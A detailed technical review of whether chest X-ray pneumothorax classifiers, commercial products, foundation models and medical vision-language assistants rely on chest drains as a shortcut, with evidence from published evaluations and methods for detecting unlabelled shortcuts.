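Portable films are probably like chest drains in this respect, since hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed. But the decision to use a portable machine usually comes before the diagnosis, so the cue can be present in an undiagnosed patient's film. A pneumonia classifier that relied on it would give higher scores to bedridden patients, whether or not they had pneumonia, and might miss the disease in someone who walked into the X-ray room.

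## Do commercial pneumothorax products share the fault?

Hospitals generally buy finished products instead of running research networks such as CheXNet. Makers train these products on private image collections, so the products may not share the failures of networks trained on public data. Published tests of two products, one from Annalise.ai and one from Fujifilm, report results separately for patients with and without a drain, and neither found that the product did worse without one. Most other evaluations report only overall figures or break them down by other features, so they don't show whether the products they tested do worse without a drain.

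### A product tested by drain status

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested version 1.2 of Annalise CXR, which reports up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray. These include chest drains, fractures and subcutaneous emphysema, so the training labels distinguished a drain from a pneumothorax.

The test set had 2,568 studies from 2,286 patients. A study is all the images from one examination. A private Australian radiology practice supplied 57% of the studies and MIMIC-CXR the rest. The software rejected 11 studies as unsuitable, none of which showed a pneumothorax. Three thoracic radiologists labelled each study and could look at the patient's earlier and later films, reports and any chest CT scans. They labelled tension pneumothorax separately from simple pneumothorax.

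The table gives the number of cases and the AUC for each subgroup. Each AUC compares positives and negatives from the same subgroup.

| Subgroup | Studies | Simple cases | AUC, simple | Tension cases | AUC, tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,557 | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No drain | 2,277 | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No fracture or removed rib | 2,017 | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| No subcutaneous emphysema | 2,409 | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
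| Lying or half sitting | 595 | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

For simple pneumothorax without a drain, the 95% confidence interval is 0.979 to 0.992. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured 0.77 for a copy of CheXNet on positives without a drain. The two tests used different films and labels of different quality, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

Seah and colleagues had decided in advance that a fall of more than 0.05 would matter clinically. The largest fall was 0.013, for patients who were not upright. They conclude that a comprehensively trained network "can be resilient to hidden stratification".

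Annalise.ai paid for the study. Nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it, and one of the nine was among the three radiologists who labelled the films. Oakden-Rayner, who first described the drain problem in public models, was a co-author and declared no interests. Her involvement makes it less likely that the team overlooked something obvious about drains, but it doesn't replace a test by people outside the company. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their test films came from the same population as the training films, and call for tests elsewhere.

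### Leaving out patients with drains

The "no drain" row is the result a developer would get by excluding every patient with a drain from the test. Such a test measures performance on the patients who matter most, and the drain-only rule would fail it. But it can't show whether a classifier that passes also uses drains as a cue.

The mixed classifier described earlier, which has an AUC of 0.80 from the lung alone, illustrates this. The table uses the SIIM-ACR counts to compare it with a classifier that uses the same lung evidence but not drains.

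| Films left out of the test | AUC, ignores drains | AUC, mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| All films with a drain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only positives with a drain | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only negatives with a drain | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The two classifiers are indistinguishable when all films showing chest drains are removed. Removing these films from only one class can raise or lower the mixed classifier's score, so a paper that reports having "excluded patients with chest drains" needs to state whether the exclusion applied to both positives and negatives.

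A test that excludes films with drains also can't show how often the product raises false alarms on follow-up films. The AUC alone doesn't show how many new cases the product would flag. To show that, the developer has to report sensitivity on films without drains, at the cut-off the product uses in hospitals.

Seah and colleagues report the AUC both with and without the films that show a drain, which is more informative than only excluding those films. Their counts imply that 101 of the 166 simple pneumothoraces (61%) had a drain, compared with 179 of the 2,391 other studies (7%). A classifier that treated drains as evidence of pneumothorax should therefore have done better on the full test set than on the studies without drains, but the product did slightly worse.

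Assuming bell curves of equal width again, a classifier that had an AUC of 0.986 on undrained studies and gave the drain its full statistical weight would have an overall AUC of about 0.991. The product's overall AUC was 0.981. The confidence interval for the difference between its undrained and overall AUCs, adjusted for the number of comparisons, narrowly excludes the predicted difference. The result therefore counts against ordinary reliance on the drain, although the expected effect was only 0.005.

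That effect is small because the product already ranks undrained studies so well. At a specificity of 95%, the imaginary classifier would find about 99% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 91% of those without. If it ignored drains, it would find 93% of both. The shortcut makes a strong classifier miss far fewer untreated patients than a weak one, but both AUCs could be excellent even with a gap of eight percentage points in sensitivity. Seah and colleagues do not report sensitivities by drain status.

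The study also gives no result for the hardest pairing, in which only the negative image has a drain. These pairs make up about 3% of the total for simple pneumothorax and hardly affect the overall AUC, so any AUC from about 0.5 to 1 on them would fit the published figures. CheXNet came close to 0.5 on such pairs in Munich. A product that does so well elsewhere is unlikely to score that low, but the study doesn't rule it out.

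### Did the separate drain labels help?

Seah and colleagues attribute the product's resilience to its training on many separately labelled findings. As evidence, they note that the AUC fell most for posture, the only one of their subgroups without a label in training. They call this evidence circumstantial and point out that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient isn't upright, which alone could explain the fall.

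A better test would compare the product with a second network trained on the same films without the drain labels. Without that comparison, the result could equally be due to more training films, more reliable pneumothorax labels or a larger share of undrained positives. Seah and colleagues also suggest that a network already very good at a task may rely less on unintended cues. They expect worse hidden stratification for findings that the product detects less well.

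A companion study doesn't settle this. In *Analysis of line and tube detection performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested whether a commercial network could find three kinds of device: catheters in the large central veins, feeding tubes and breathing tubes. The test set had 2,568 studies from Australia and the USA, and the subgroups this time were different types of each device. The AUC was above 0.99 for detecting a device and between 0.86 and 0.91 for judging its position.

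Chest drains were not one of the three devices. Even if they had been, a network that detects a tube perfectly could still use it as evidence of disease.

### Films from intensive care, checked by CT

*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on patients X-rayed lying down in the emergency department or intensive care unit of the University of Tokyo Hospital, which uses the product. Each patient also had a CT scan within six hours, which served as the reference standard. CT shows air in front of the lung that an X-ray can miss, so patients with leftover air were much less likely to be labelled negative than in the Munich collection.

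The study counted each side of the chest separately, with 114 sides showing a pneumothorax and 340 without one. After adjustment for repeated examinations of the same patient, sensitivity was 61.0% and specificity was 94.3%. Sensitivity was 97.4% for air pockets deeper than 35 millimetres on CT, but 44.9% for smaller ones.

Fifty of the 114 pneumothoraces had a drain. The software found 34 of those 50 (68%) and 42 of the 64 without a drain (66%). From the same counts, Nakamura and colleagues report that 45% of the detected cases and 42% of the missed ones had a drain, which was not a significant difference (*P* = 0.89).

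With so few cases, a rough 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference runs from 15 points in favour of undrained cases to 20 points in favour of drained ones. This excludes a gap as large as the 45 points that Li and colleagues found for SegFormer on small pneumothoraces, but not one of ten points.

Differences in pneumothorax size could also have hidden an effect of drains. If the drained pneumothoraces had already shrunk, they would have been harder to detect, and using the drains as a cue could have raised their detection rate to match that of the others. Nakamura and colleagues adjusted for size in a later analysis, but they left drains out of it because the unadjusted comparison had shown no difference.

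The researchers excluded 22 further pneumothoraces because a drain inserted between the CT scan and the X-ray would have changed the amount of air. Some of these may have been new cases serious enough to need immediate treatment. If the X-ray came before the CT scan, the exclusion removed the kind of film on which a missed pneumothorax would do the most harm. The paper doesn't report which examination came first for these patients.

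The scoring was stricter than in most studies because a detection counted only if the software highlighted a region that contained a pneumothorax. Highlighting a drain elsewhere in the chest would not have counted. But drains often lie within the pneumothorax, where highlighting the drain could still have counted.

The 19 false alarms provide a little more evidence. Nakamura and colleagues attribute ten to skin folds, four to air-filled spaces within diseased lungs, two to subcutaneous emphysema, two to medical devices outside the body, one to changes after surgery and none to a chest drain. But they do not say how many of the 340 negative sides had a drain, so the specificity for negative sides with a drain is unknown.

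### Evaluations without a result for drains

Other evaluations have larger test sets or cover more products, but their published results do not show whether the products rely on chest drains. Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Detection of Pneumothorax*, used films from four American hospitals. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, tested Siemens' AI-Rad Companion on consecutive patients in Germany. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR in Taiwan, alone and as an aid to 18 readers.

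*Commercially available chest radiograph AI tools for detecting airspace disease* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares four products on the same films from Danish hospitals. According to Diagnostic Imaging, these were Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgencies, ChestEye and AI-Rad Companion. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) previews a conference talk from Oxford that compares nine products approved for sale in Europe.

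| Evaluation | Patients or films | With pneumothorax | AUC | Patients with drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis and colleagues | 985 | 435 | 0.979 | abstract gives no separate result |
| Niehoff and colleagues | 499 | 10 | 0.830 | not mentioned, probably included |
| Ho and colleagues | 125 | 52 | 0.965 | not excluded, no separate result |
| Plesner and colleagues | 2,040 | – | 0.89–0.97 | abstract names other subgroups |
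| Carey | 394 | – | – | not mentioned |

Hillis and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.987 for tension pneumothorax. For each positive film, they took the next negative film from the same machine, so a classifier could gain little by recognising the scanner or the hospital. This matching wouldn't remove the link between drains and pneumothorax. They did examine at least one misleading feature, since Ho and colleagues quote the study's AUCs as 0.964 for films with skin folds and 0.982 for films without.

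AI-Rad Companion's result is the lowest in the table and the least certain. The product found seven of the ten pneumothoraces and raised 23 false alarms. Radiologists also identified seven in their routine reports. With only ten cases, the product's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and dividing the cases by drain status would have shown almost nothing. The product analyses only back-to-front films, for which patients usually stand, so the test probably included few patients with drains.

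Ho and colleagues had a radiologist choose the films and include extra examples of skin folds, because these often mislead readers. They mention chest drains as a known source of false alarms in AI products but did not analyse them. Using the software raised the AUC of junior radiographers from 0.607 to 0.837 and that of qualified radiologists from 0.908 to 0.933. In the Tokyo study, it raised residents' sensitivity from 46.8% to 57.3%. Neither group reports whether readers improved on films with a drain or on those without, although that determines how many additional diagnoses the software would bring.

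Plesner and colleagues broke down sensitivity and specificity by the severity of the finding, the number of findings on the film and the direction of the beam. The four products' sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%. Their specificity was 99–100% on films with at most one finding and 96–99% on films with four or more. Films with many findings come from sicker patients, who are more likely to have a drain, so a product that treated every drain as a pneumothorax should have raised many more false alarms on those films. The small drop in specificity is mildly reassuring, but without a count of drains it doesn't rule out false alarms on films that show one.

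One of the researchers told Healio (2023) that future products should also use patient information and earlier X-rays. An earlier X-ray could help a product distinguish a new pneumothorax from one that doctors have already drained, which may not be possible from a single image.

The Oxford group's nine products differed even more, with sensitivities from 54.3% to 92.5% on the same films. Because products vary this much, the Annalise and Fujifilm results don't show that products nobody has tested by drain status are free of the fault. The results may not hold for later versions of the same products either, because a maker can retrain a network between versions.

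### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, a maker needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling this kind of software. The FDA (2022) cleared Annalise's product for sorting urgent pneumothorax films after finding it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. It placed the product under regulation 21 CFR 892.2080, which covers software that alerts staff to urgent images.

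That regulation requires enough test cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each. Its examples include groups defined by clinically relevant confounders, which are features that could distort the result, and by how the image was taken. A chest drain fits this definition of a confounder well, but the regulation does not mention drains or any other specific feature of a chest film, so makers and FDA reviewers have to decide which groups matter for a given product.

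The consultancy Innolitics publishes short digests of FDA clearances. According to its *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, the Annalise test used 949 films from four hospital networks, 413 of them positive. For another product, qXR-PTX-PE, Innolitics gives an AUC of 0.989 and lists age and sex as the subgroups. Its digest *Radify Triage* lists the same subgroups for a product with an AUC of 0.974. The longest list of subgroups is in its *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, which adds the make of the X-ray machine and the size and location of the pneumothorax.

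None of these digests gives results by drain status. The makers may have tested for this, since a digest can omit details that they gave the FDA. But a hospital comparing products from the digests alone would find high AUCs and reassuring results for men and women, and still not know how well any product detects a pneumothorax before treatment.

Annalise's clearance also limits how hospitals may use its product. According to Innolitics, the software can move a film up the queue, but staff may not use it to rule out a pneumothorax. A clinician still reads every film, so a case the software misses should be diagnosed late rather than not at all. That delay could still be dangerous for a patient with an untreated tension pneumothorax.

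## Do foundation models still use the drain?

Developers pretrain a foundation model on a very large image collection so that others can adapt it to particular tasks, such as finding a pneumothorax. In *linear probing*, researchers freeze the model and train only a one-layer classifier on its internal features. In *fine-tuning*, they also adjust the model itself. In *zero-shot* use, they train nothing further and score a film by how closely its features match a written phrase, such as "pneumothorax". Research groups have tested models on films with and without drains in all three settings, and nearly every model did better when a drain was visible.

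Pretraining could have helped because it gives a network many more untreated pneumothoraces to learn from. But a larger collection of hospital films also contains more drains, and the drains are still linked to pneumothorax.

### Eight models and the smallest pneumothoraces

Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models on the balanced SIIM-ACR subset whose drain counts appear earlier. Six had chest X-rays in their pretraining data, and the other two, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, are general models for ordinary images. The researchers trained and tested each model in five rounds, with different test patients each time.

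They also analyzed the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces separately (457 with a drain and 138 without). The table gives each model's median AUC for pneumothoraces of all sizes and its median sensitivity for these small ones. All columns are for linear probes except the last, which is for fine-tuned models.

| Model | Pretraining | AUC, all sizes | Small, drain | Small, no drain | Small, no drain, fine-tuned |
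|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | medical images and labels | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.483 | 0.586 |
| MedImageInsight | medical images and text | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.500 | 0.720 |
| CheXagent | medical images and text | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.520 | 0.448 |
| RAD-DINO | medical images only | 0.915 | 0.935 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| MedSigLIP | medical images and text | 0.913 | 0.956 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| BiomedCLIP | medical images and text | 0.877 | 0.837 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
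| SigLIP2 | general images and text | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.440 | 0.379 |
| DINOv2 | general images only | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.583 | 0.500 |

With linear probes, every model detected a much larger share of small pneumothoraces when a drain was present. The gap ranged from 25 percentage points for DINOv2 to 47 for MedImageInsight. SegFormer, the network trained from scratch, had a gap of 45 points, so pretraining did not clearly reduce the gap.

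Medical pretraining seems to have helped mainly on films with drains. Most of the medical models found more of the small drained cases than the two general models did, but they had no clear advantage on the small undrained ones. Each round tested only about 28 small undrained cases, so the models' ranking on those cases is unreliable. The medical models may also have raised fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity.

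Li and colleagues are too harsh in describing the probes' results without a drain as no better than random guessing. They base this on sensitivities close to 50%, but random guessing would also flag half of the negatives, and sensitivity doesn't show how many negatives a model flags. The paper gives no specificity by drain status, but Ark+'s overall AUC allows a rough estimate. If its scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies midway between them, Ark+ wrongly flags about 10% of negatives. At that rate, its 48% sensitivity for small undrained cases is poor but better than chance.

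The models can miss these 138 small undrained cases and still have high overall AUCs, because the cases make up 5.8% of the positives. Ranking them at random would lower an otherwise perfect model's AUC by only about 0.03.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning significantly raised sensitivity on small cases without a drain for only two models, MedImageInsight and Ark+. Median sensitivity fell for the other six, but not significantly. At its best, MedImageInsight reached a sensitivity of 0.720, so it missed 28% of these cases, compared with about 4% of small cases with a drain.

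Even MedImageInsight's improvement is hard to interpret. Its overall AUC barely changed, from 0.958 to 0.959, and fine-tuning may simply have made the model flag more films of every kind. Sensitivity on films with a drain was already close to 100%, so it could hardly have risen further. Specificity on films without a drain would show whether the model was flagging more films indiscriminately.

The gains may have been small because Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network gently, at a thousandth of the learning rate they used for the new final layer. Yet the same procedure clearly improved most models' outlines of the air in a pneumothorax, so it was strong enough to change some features. Using the drain also still improved predictions on the training films.

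CheXagent's pretraining data included SIIM-ACR, so its AUC of 0.954 may overstate its performance on new films. Even so, it detected only about half of the small pneumothoraces without a drain. Some of the other models may also have been trained on these films, since SIIM-ACR is part of the widely used NIH-CXR14 dataset.

RAD-DINO's pretraining used images without reports or labels, so nothing in that stage connected a drain with the word "pneumothorax". The probe on its features still found 94% of the small pneumothoraces with a drain and 52% of those without. If the drain caused that difference, the probe probably learned the connection from the SIIM-ACR labels used to train it. Pretraining only had to supply features from which a one-layer classifier could detect a drain.

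### Classifying and outlining

Li and colleagues also trained the models to outline the air. On small pneumothoraces, the linear probes' outlines were poor with or without a drain. Their overlap with the radiologists' outlines ranged from 0.07 to 0.28 without a drain and from 0.08 to 0.23 with one. After fine-tuning, all eight models had a slightly higher median overlap on the films without a drain.

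As with SegFormer, the outlines make it unlikely that the models missed undrained pneumothoraces simply because these were fainter. A drain is good evidence that a film is positive, but it doesn't trace the edge of the lung, so it helps a model much less with outlining the air than with classifying the film. The researchers also trained the outlining models only on positive films, so those models never had to decide whether a pneumothorax was present.

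Li and colleagues conclude from the poor outlines that the pretrained features may lack fine detail. This is plausible, particularly because the same models outlined the heart well, with overlaps of 0.89 to 0.94 before fine-tuning. But a low overlap doesn't prove that a model failed to locate the air, because small errors in position greatly reduce the overlap when the target is small. The smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces cover on average 0.2% of the image, or about 500 pixels in an image of 512 by 512. If the air forms a strip ten pixels wide, an outline with the right shape but five pixels too far to one side has an overlap of only 0.5.

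### Models that match films with words

Zero-shot tests remove one possible source of the shortcut, because nobody trains a new classifier on pneumothorax labels. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-based models this way: MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP. CLIP is a method for training a model to give an image and its matching text similar features. To score an X-ray, the researchers compared its features with those of two phrases, "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and converted the two similarities into a probability.

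They used the official NIH-CXR14 test set and compared two groups, one in which every positive had a drain and one in which none did. Their main measure, the AUPRC, is the area under a curve that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Because it depends on how common positives are, they adjusted it:

$$\text{adjusted AUPRC} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(\text{share of positives})}$$

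The adjusted AUPRC is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If 5% of the films are positive, for example, an AUPRC of 0.22 becomes about 0.5 after adjustment.

Five of the six models scored higher with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The abstract says that all six did worse without drains, but the results section lists CXR-CLIP as an exception. CXR-CLIP's AUC for pneumothorax on films from MIMIC-CXR was only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose when the drain was missing.

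If the other five models rely on drains, they must have learned to do so in pretraining, and one likely source is the radiology reports. A radiologist who describes a treated pneumothorax usually mentions the drain too, so recognising a drain helps a model match the film with its report. As a result, the model's representation of drains ends up close to its representation of the word "pneumothorax".

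Sourget and colleagues used the NIH-CXR14 labels, which are less reliable for positives without a drain, so their evidence is weaker than Li and colleagues' in that respect. They also do not specify which negatives they compared with each group.

All six models were poorly calibrated, though MedImageInsight was the best of them. CXR-CLIP, CheXzero and MedCLIP gave every film a probability close to 0.5, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from seeing the probability for one film. A probability of 0.5 is also far too high for most films, since only about one in ten in the test set is positive. MedCLIP and CheXzero still ranked films fairly well, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.80 on MIMIC-CXR, because tiny differences around 0.5 are enough for a ranking.

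The overlap between films with and without drains on Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' two-dimensional map is weak evidence that their network ignored drains. Sourget and colleagues found that films of men and women were mixed together on a similar map of MedImageInsight's features, yet a linear probe of those features identified the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.98.

### A smaller gap in MedCLIP

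Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP with linear probes instead of written phrases. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image network, one after each of 16 blocks of layers and one at the end, and trained them on NIH-CXR14. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found for a copy of CheXNet on the same archive.

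The main reason is probably the choice of negatives. In the MedCLIP test, each group of positives seems to have been compared with negatives of the same drain status, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues probably used the same negatives for both groups.

The drain labels on the negatives are a second reason for caution. A network trained by Sourget and colleagues produced them, and it marked 46% of the negatives as having a drain. That share is high enough to suggest that many of the labels are wrong, though nobody has checked them all.

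Wrong labels would not necessarily make the gap smaller. If the errors were random, both groups of positives would be compared with the same mixture of negatives, and the gap from the shortcut would reappear. Errors could shrink the gap if the labelling network mistook other tubes and wires for drains. The group labelled as having drains would then contain many very ill patients, whose films may be harder to tell apart from positives, and this would lower the AUC for films with drains.

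Pedersen and colleagues also tracked the probes' confidence, measured as the distance of a score from 0.5, through the network. Confidence stayed low and stable for the first 13 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for positives but remained below 0.25 for negatives. They interpret this late separation as a sign of a local shortcut, because artificial squares had produced a similar pattern in earlier experiments.

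However, the positives without drains separated from the negatives at the same point, as one would also expect if the network recognised collapsed lungs in its late layers. Negatives with a drain had higher confidence than negatives without one, but confidence here is the score's distance from 0.5. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 both count as 0.2, so the curves can't show whether drains made the probes more likely to predict a pneumothorax.

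### Attention heads before and after fine-tuning

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found an attention head that focused on printed text in the corner of the film. They also tested whether fine-tuning removes this kind of focus from a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. The head put up to 35% of its attention on one of the film's 196 patches, nearly three times as much as any other head did. Two other transformers had similar heads, which focused on the corner in 80% and 88% of the same COVID-19 films.

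The researchers then fine-tuned every layer on chest X-rays. The head had focused on the corner in 123 films before fine-tuning, and it still did in 121 of them afterwards. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen this focus, but the overall rate rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two films. They also used only 200 images for fine-tuning, too few to show what training on a full hospital archive would do.

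The study did not test drains, and its measure compares only the top left corner of the image with the centre. So it is evidence that an attention pattern can survive light fine-tuning, but not that a pretrained transformer relies on drains for its diagnosis.

### Assistants that answer in words

Multimodal assistants write answers to questions about an image. No published test seems to split their answers, or the output of programs that write whole X-ray reports, by drain status. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) comes closest. It splits the results of linear probes on four assistants' internal features this way.

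They asked five openly available assistants yes-or-no questions about films from NIH-CXR14, including 432 with a pneumothorax and 432 without. They then repeated the pneumothorax questions with equal numbers of films from SIIM-ACR. The table leaves out the fifth assistant, MedVLM-R1, which answered "no" to almost everything. It also includes the drain-only rule, whose scores come from Li and colleagues' drain counts.

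| | Sensitivity, NIH-CXR14 | Sensitivity, SIIM-ACR | False alarms, SIIM-ACR | Probe AUC, NIH-CXR14 | Probe AUC, positives without drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 86% | 25% | 0.786 | 0.598 |
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 47% | 5% | 0.819 | 0.631 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.613 | 0.411 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.421 |
| Drain-only rule | – | 74% | 11% | – | – |

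HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen never reported a pneumothorax, and the drain shortcut can't explain their failure. When asked about drains in a sample of 150 pneumothorax-positive films, Qwen reported one in 53%, yet it answered "no" to pneumothorax in every case. If it had treated drains as evidence of pneumothorax, it would have answered "yes" for many of these films. A version of Qwen about ten times as large found only 4% of the pneumothorax cases in NIH-CXR14.

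Lingshu and MedGemma could be using drains. The AUCs of their probes fell by almost 0.19 when Kale and Bajwa kept only positives without a drain. But only 92 films remained, and a model rather than a person had labelled the drains. Kale and Bajwa also don't state whether they retrained the probes for this test. If they did, having fewer positives could explain part of the fall.

A second check suggests less reliance on the drain. When the researchers removed the direction in the assistants' features that corresponded to a drain, the AUCs changed by at most 0.067. This check may underestimate the drain's influence, because a network can store information about an object in more than one direction.

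Kale and Bajwa treat SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because radiologists outlined the air in each positive image. The outlines make the labels more reliable, but the drains are still in the images. A drain-only rule has an AUC of 0.81 on Li and colleagues' subset, which is higher than the AUCs of the probes on HuatuoGPT-Vision (0.746) and Qwen (0.716). So those two results can't establish that the assistants' features contain information about the lung.

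On SIIM-ACR, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.806 for Lingshu, the best of the five assistants, and 0.813 for the drain-only rule. A model that relied mostly on the air should find large pneumothoraces more easily, but Lingshu detected 85% of the smallest third, 90% of the middle third and 83% of the largest. MedGemma's sensitivity did rise with size, from 40% to 55%. Splitting the assistants' existing answers by whether the X-ray shows a drain would show much more directly whether either model uses the shortcut.

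Tests of the large commercial assistants provide even less evidence. *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* evaluated ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced, on 172 emergency patients with a pneumothorax. Its abstract breaks down the results by age and pneumothorax size, but not by whether a drain was present. It mentions no patients without a pneumothorax, and an assistant that always reported a pneumothorax would have scored 100% on these 172.

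*Sage-Med* (2026), a paper that presents a competing model, includes an example of two newer models interpreting the same film. The radiologist reported a drain and a small, unchanged pneumothorax. GPT-6.2-Sol correctly reported the drain but no pneumothorax, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned no drain and reported no new pneumothorax. The drain shortcut would not cause either error, but a single film chosen by a competitor does not show how often these assistants rely on drains.

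## How can a shortcut that nobody has labelled be found?

Chest X-ray archives have labels for diseases, but rarely for the tubes, wires and markers on the same films. A developer who already suspects one of these objects can label the films that show it and compare the classifier's scores on films with and without it. Otherwise, the developer has to look for something that the misread films have in common, as Oakden-Rayner did in 2019 when she reviewed a network's errors. Methods that need less prior knowledge can find more surprising cues, but their results are harder to interpret.

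### Labelling the suspected cue by hand

Drains are easier to recognise than most diseases, so labelling them doesn't always take a radiologist. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two of the team, with a background in data science but not medicine, studied guides to chest tubes and then independently labelled 3,709 pneumothorax films from NIH-CXR14. They rated how certain they were that each film showed a drain. The resulting collection, NEATX, keeps the 3,543 films on which both were certain.

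They also labelled four types of tube on 1,011 PadChest films. For drains, their labels agreed with PadChest's own with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By comparison, Cheplygina and colleagues found moderate agreement at best between the disease labels in NIH-CXR14 and three sets of expert readings.

They compared the non-expert labels with a radiologist's indirectly. The radiologist, Oakden-Rayner, had labelled drains on 1,592 other films, so they trained a drain detector on the non-expert labels and tested it on hers. The detector's AUC was 0.921 on held-out non-expert labels and 0.896 on the radiologist labels that the annotators had not used for practice.

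The two sources differ much more in the share of films with drains. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) report drains on 49.5% of men's and 42.8% of women's pneumothorax films in the non-expert set, compared with Oakden-Rayner's 80% for films from the same archive. They treat this difference as a reason for caution. Part of it may come from differences between the patients, because Oakden-Rayner's films seem to be from the official test set, where pneumothorax is about three times as common as in the training set.

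NEATX and the students' labels for CheXpert both leave out films on which the annotators could not agree or were unsure. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes many faint or half-hidden drains. A test on the clear cases may therefore overstate how strongly a classifier responds to a typical drain. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend non-expert labels for training but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

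### Automatic drain detectors

Labelling a whole archive by hand is slow, so several groups trained a network on a few thousand labelled films and used it to label the rest.

| Detector | Training labels | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheplygina and colleagues | NEATX | radiologist's labels | AUC 0.896 |
| *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* | NEATX | held-out NEATX films | sensitivity 100%, accuracy 97.1% |
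| Kina and Petersen | students' CheXpert labels | 60 balanced films | AUC 0.84 |
| Sourget and colleagues | NEATX | a few negatives, viewed by Pedersen and colleagues | three missed drains |

The detector with 100% sensitivity had an easy test. NEATX contains only films on which two people were certain, and all of them are labelled positive for pneumothorax. The detector also used a very low cut-off of 0.05, which favours sensitivity.

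The detector missed no drains, so its 2.9% of errors were all false alarms. If a little under half of the test films had a drain, as in NEATX overall, its specificity was about 95%. Drains are much rarer on films without a pneumothorax. If 13% of those films had a drain, as in the Munich data, then 130 out of 1,000 would show one, and the detector would wrongly report drains on about 47 others. More than a quarter of its "drain" labels would then be wrong, even if it did as well on these films as on the pneumothorax films it was trained on.

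The three missed drains show that automatic labelling can also mark an image "no drain" when a drain is present. Pedersen and colleagues report such errors in three of the five images they examined, but this isn't an error rate, because the five seem to be the ones they illustrate. The other two are the blank grey image and the skull X-ray mentioned earlier. If 60% of all the "no drain" labels on negatives were wrong, at least a third of the negatives would have a drain, compared with 13% in Munich.

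Because their detector was only modestly accurate, Kina and Petersen kept only films with very high or very low drain scores. Murali and colleagues avoided hand labelling. Radiologists listed terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube", software searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for them, and a network was trained to predict the search results from the films. On NIH-CXR14, this network closely reproduced Oakden-Rayner's gap between films with and without drains. That is encouraging, but a detector that responded to other signs of treatment could have produced a similar gap.

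Wrong drain labels usually make a shortcut look smaller. Suppose a share $a$ of the positives labelled "no drain" do show one, and a share $b$ of those labelled "drain" do not. If the errors have nothing to do with the classifier's scores, and both groups face the same negatives, then

$$\text{measured AUC gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true AUC gap}$$

With 15% errors in each group, a true gap of 0.17 would appear as 0.12. Real errors are less random than this formula assumes. All three missed drains were small and near the corner of the film, and a pneumothorax classifier may overlook them too. The gap would then shrink less than predicted.

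### Editing the film

Erasing the drain from a film shows how the drain affects a classifier's score, because everything else in the film stays the same. Comparing films labelled as with or without drains doesn't isolate that effect, because the two groups of patients differ in many other ways. In the earlier example of the man with chest pain, erasing the drain from the second film would lower the simple network's probability from 95% to 47%, while a classifier that ignored drains would keep the same score. If an edit instead removes the air and keeps the drain, and the score stays high, the drain is probably responsible.

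Generative models can now make such edits from a written instruction, though they may change more than the instruction specifies. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined an existing generator of artificial chest X-rays with a method for modifying images. They used it to add diseases to normal films, not to add or remove drains. For each patient, they compared a classifier's scores on the original film and on six edited versions, each with one added finding.

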